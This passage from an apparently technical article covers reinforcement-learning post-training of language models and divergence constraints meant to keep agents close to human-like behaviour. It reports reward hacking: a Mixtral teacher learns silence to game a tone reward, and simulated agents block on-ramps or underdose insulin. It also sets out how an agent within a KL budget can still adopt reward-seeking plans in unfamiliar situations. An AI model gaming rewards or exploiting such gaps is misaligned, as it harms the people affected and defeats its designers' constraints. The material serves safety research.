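Wu and colleagues also tested the earlier ProRL on puzzles that are not in the table. On a few types, it stayed ahead of the starting model at every number of attempts they tried. On puzzles about coloring a 20-point graph, ProRL solved 88% on the first attempt and all of them within eight. The starting model solved none on the first attempt and 90% after 4,096. On a planning task called boxnet, ProRL still led by 49% to 35% after 16,384 attempts.

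Wu and colleagues suggest that ProRL may have learned to combine steps that the starting model performed unreliably, or to write answers in the format the checker accepts. Formatting clearly mattered, since ProRL had trained on this family of puzzles, whereas the starting model used other formats so often that the researchers had to make the checker accept more of them.

The first explanation weakens the contrast between reweighting old behavior and learning something new. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it succeeds about once in 170,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, it succeeds about once in three. Each step has become three times as likely, but the whole solution has become about 59,000 times as likely. In the same way, ten sales that are each ordinary can together produce a very unusual crash.

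Training can only reinforce successes that occur. Common methods draw a small group of answers to each question and reinforce those that score above the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. With a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a group of eight contains a success less than 0.1% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by finding questions at the edge of a model's ability and giving the model a little guidance from a teacher on those, so that some attempts succeed. This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training.

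In several controlled studies, training produced skills that the starting model almost never showed. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to simplify logic circuits. After training, the model found valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. It could also reuse the shortcuts on a type of problem that had never required them in training. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers than they had trained on and to build expressions with unfamiliar structures, though some structures remained difficult.

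Researchers disagree about how much the model has to know beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that models can learn to combine skills through reinforcement learning if they already have the separate skills. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen only the separate parts didn't improve, while models that had seen worked examples with two parts learned to solve problems with three to five. *OMEGA* (2025) reports accuracy near zero in most tests that called for a new strategy.

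Ordinary training runs seem to produce such gains less often. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school math problems that a small model got right only after training, and the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge if the base model finished eight attempts and got every one wrong. This test can overcount new knowledge, since a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will get all eight attempts wrong 43% of the time. Even so, the paper attributes most gains to the model finishing within the length limit and answering more reliably.

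Nearly all these experiments used models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained one with a trillion. The range of problems it could solve first expanded and then leveled off, while its reliability kept improving. They dropped the KL penalty after the first stage because they thought it would needlessly restrict exploration.

Frontier models have since gone well beyond their training text. In October 2026, an internal Claude model found the result in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes $2^n$ steps, and under the exponential time hypothesis, every method takes time exponential in $n$. The exponent in the new algorithm's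 running time becomes a vanishing fraction of $n$ as $n$ grows, so the hypothesis is false. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

No person had written this proof, although it consists of ordinary mathematical language and code. According to the site that hosts it, people understand only "some parts" of the text. The result doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from reinforcement learning, and the base model would have given the finished proof a tiny but nonzero probability. But it does show that a model writing in human language can produce ideas that people haven't had.

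### Staying close to an imitator

A model that can go beyond human ideas may also go beyond human conduct, and the KL penalty may not prevent this because it depends on how improbable a text is, not on how harmful it is. Making a model always give an answer that the base model gives once in a billion times produces a divergence of log $10^9$, or 20.7 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is about 2.1 points, so training favors the answer if its reward exceeds that of the alternatives by more than this. A short harmful reply may add very few nats, compared with hundreds for a long and brilliant proof.

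In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell study what happens when the base model is only a learned imitation of the people a designer trusts. An agent can be close to the imitator and still far from the person it imitates. Suppose a person never takes some action and the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.005, so the imitator is a good model of the person. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because the agent sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

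Their main theorem says that such gaps are widest in unfamiliar situations. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that might describe the person, and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program that describes the person well. It has a twin that behaves identically until some event $E$ happens for the first time, and from then on pursues a near-maximal reward.
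2. The twin needs only a few more bits, enough to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good plan. Call this number $\Delta$.
3. Until $E$ happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data about the person can favor one over the other. The twin keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight.
4. When $E$ happens, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking plan a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$, and an agent can adopt that plan at a divergence of about $\Delta$ bits.

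If $\Delta$ were 20, the plan would have a probability of about one in a million, and adopting it would incur a penalty of 20 bits, or 13.9 nats. This penalty applies once, however long the agent follows the plan. Averaged over 1,000 later actions, it is about 0.014 nats per action, which looks like almost perfect imitation.

More data about the person helps very little, because it only rules out events that have already happened from counting as new. The researchers prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

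The theorem describes an idealized imitator that nobody could run, so the researchers also tested a language model, Mixtral. One copy played a teacher and another played a student. The teacher received more reward when a separate program judged the student's replies to be more positive in tone. The researchers set a fixed limit on the teacher's total divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token conversation, rather than penalizing divergence.

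With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once a transcript contains several silences, Mixtral predicts more of them. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the original Mixtral over the 20-nat teacher in 89% of pairs and over the 10-nat teacher in 85%.

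A divergence of 10 nats is about enough to make a conversation that occurs once in 22,000 times occur every time. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent after a student says "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent diverged more from human teachers than from the model that imitated them.

The experiment covers only part of the theory. Silence was a simple behavior that Mixtral could easily continue. The theorem also predicts that near-optimal plans tend to be simple, but the simplicity of silence did not come from its being optimal. The researchers also discarded one 10-nat agent that had not learned to earn much reward. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat teacher was silent in a larger share of its turns, although its average divergence per token was smaller. This still seems a sound reason for developers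 to watch the total divergence as well as the average per token.

### An imitator that asks for help

The same researchers propose a more cautious imitator as the base. It keeps a set of models of the person that are still plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

$$\nu_\alpha(a) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha} \nu(a)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$ is the set of plausible models, and a smaller $\alpha$ keeps more of them. For instance, two models of a driver at a flooded junction might disagree:

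| | Stop | Turn back | Drive on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Second model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Cautious imitator | 60% | 10% | 0% |

The cautious imitator's probabilities add up to only 70%. It uses the other 30% to ask a person what to do.

If the true description of the person is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Any policy within a given divergence of the imitator is then at least as close to the person, and it gives zero probability to any action the person would never take. For a small enough $\alpha$, the true description stays in the set with high probability, if the imitator considered it from the beginning. The probability that the imitator asks for help also tends to zero, because the cubes of that probability have a finite sum over all time.

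Nobody has a practical way to build this imitator. Several neural networks could stand in for the set of models, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might miss the same possibility. They also acknowledge that staying close to human behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves. A strict version might return a new, unfinished 3-SAT algorithm to a human supervisor who wouldn't know how to continue it.

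### Constraining the situations an agent reaches

An agent can also cause harm through a series of actions that each look normal. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that doses insulin in a simulation of diabetes, with a proxy reward that gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

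They therefore compare policies by their occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, which is how often policy $\pi$ reaches situation $s$ and takes action $a$ there, with later steps counting for less. They call a proxy reward reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy reaches. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for good traffic flow among human drivers. But simulated cars that maximized it blocked the on-ramps, which let the cars already on the highway go faster and left everyone else waiting. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation measured among them did not reflect it.

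Let $\rho$ be the correlation, $G$ the policy's improvement over the base policy in true reward, and $\tilde G$ its improvement in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the base policy. As long as the policy does nothing that the base policy never does, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

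With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy improvement of 1 and a $\chi^2$ of 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5. If the same proxy improvement requires a $\chi^2$ of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. They also prove that almost none of the penalties that depend only on actions can give such a guarantee.

The $\chi^2$ divergence also penalizes rare events more heavily than the KL divergence. If a policy makes something 1,000 times as likely as the base policy does, the term inside the average is 999 for $\chi^2$ and log 1,000, or 6.9, for KL.

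Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of constraint in simulations. The figures are true rewards, so numbers closer to zero are better:

| | Blood sugar (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Traffic (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward, no constraint | −599.0 | −29.6 | −57.4 |
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.3 | −2.28 |
| KL penalty on actions | −73.4 | −12.2 | −1.33 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 | −11.2 | −1.15 |
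| Training on the true reward | −43.4 | −2.7 | −0.93 |

In the blood sugar task, the penalty on actions prevented disaster but didn't improve on the base policy. The penalty on situations achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11%, so the advantage depends heavily on the task. The table also makes both penalties look better than they would in practice, because the researchers chose the best weight for each using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. The penalties on situations did seem to work over a wider range of weights.

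For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, the two kinds of constraint are the same, because the model doesn't influence which prompts it receives. That may be why penalties on actions have worked fairly well for chatbots. But an agent that runs programs or holds a long conversation influences what it sees next. A coding agent could make a series of changes that each resemble a programmer's and still end up with access to systems that no programmer on the project would have touched.

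Constraining situations is harder than constraining actions, because nobody can directly calculate how often a policy will reach each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the situations the agent reaches from those the base policy reaches, and use its output to estimate how much the two differ. Their guarantee also takes the base policy as given. If that policy is a learned imitator, situations reached only through its mistakes count as familiar, and an agent can seek them out.
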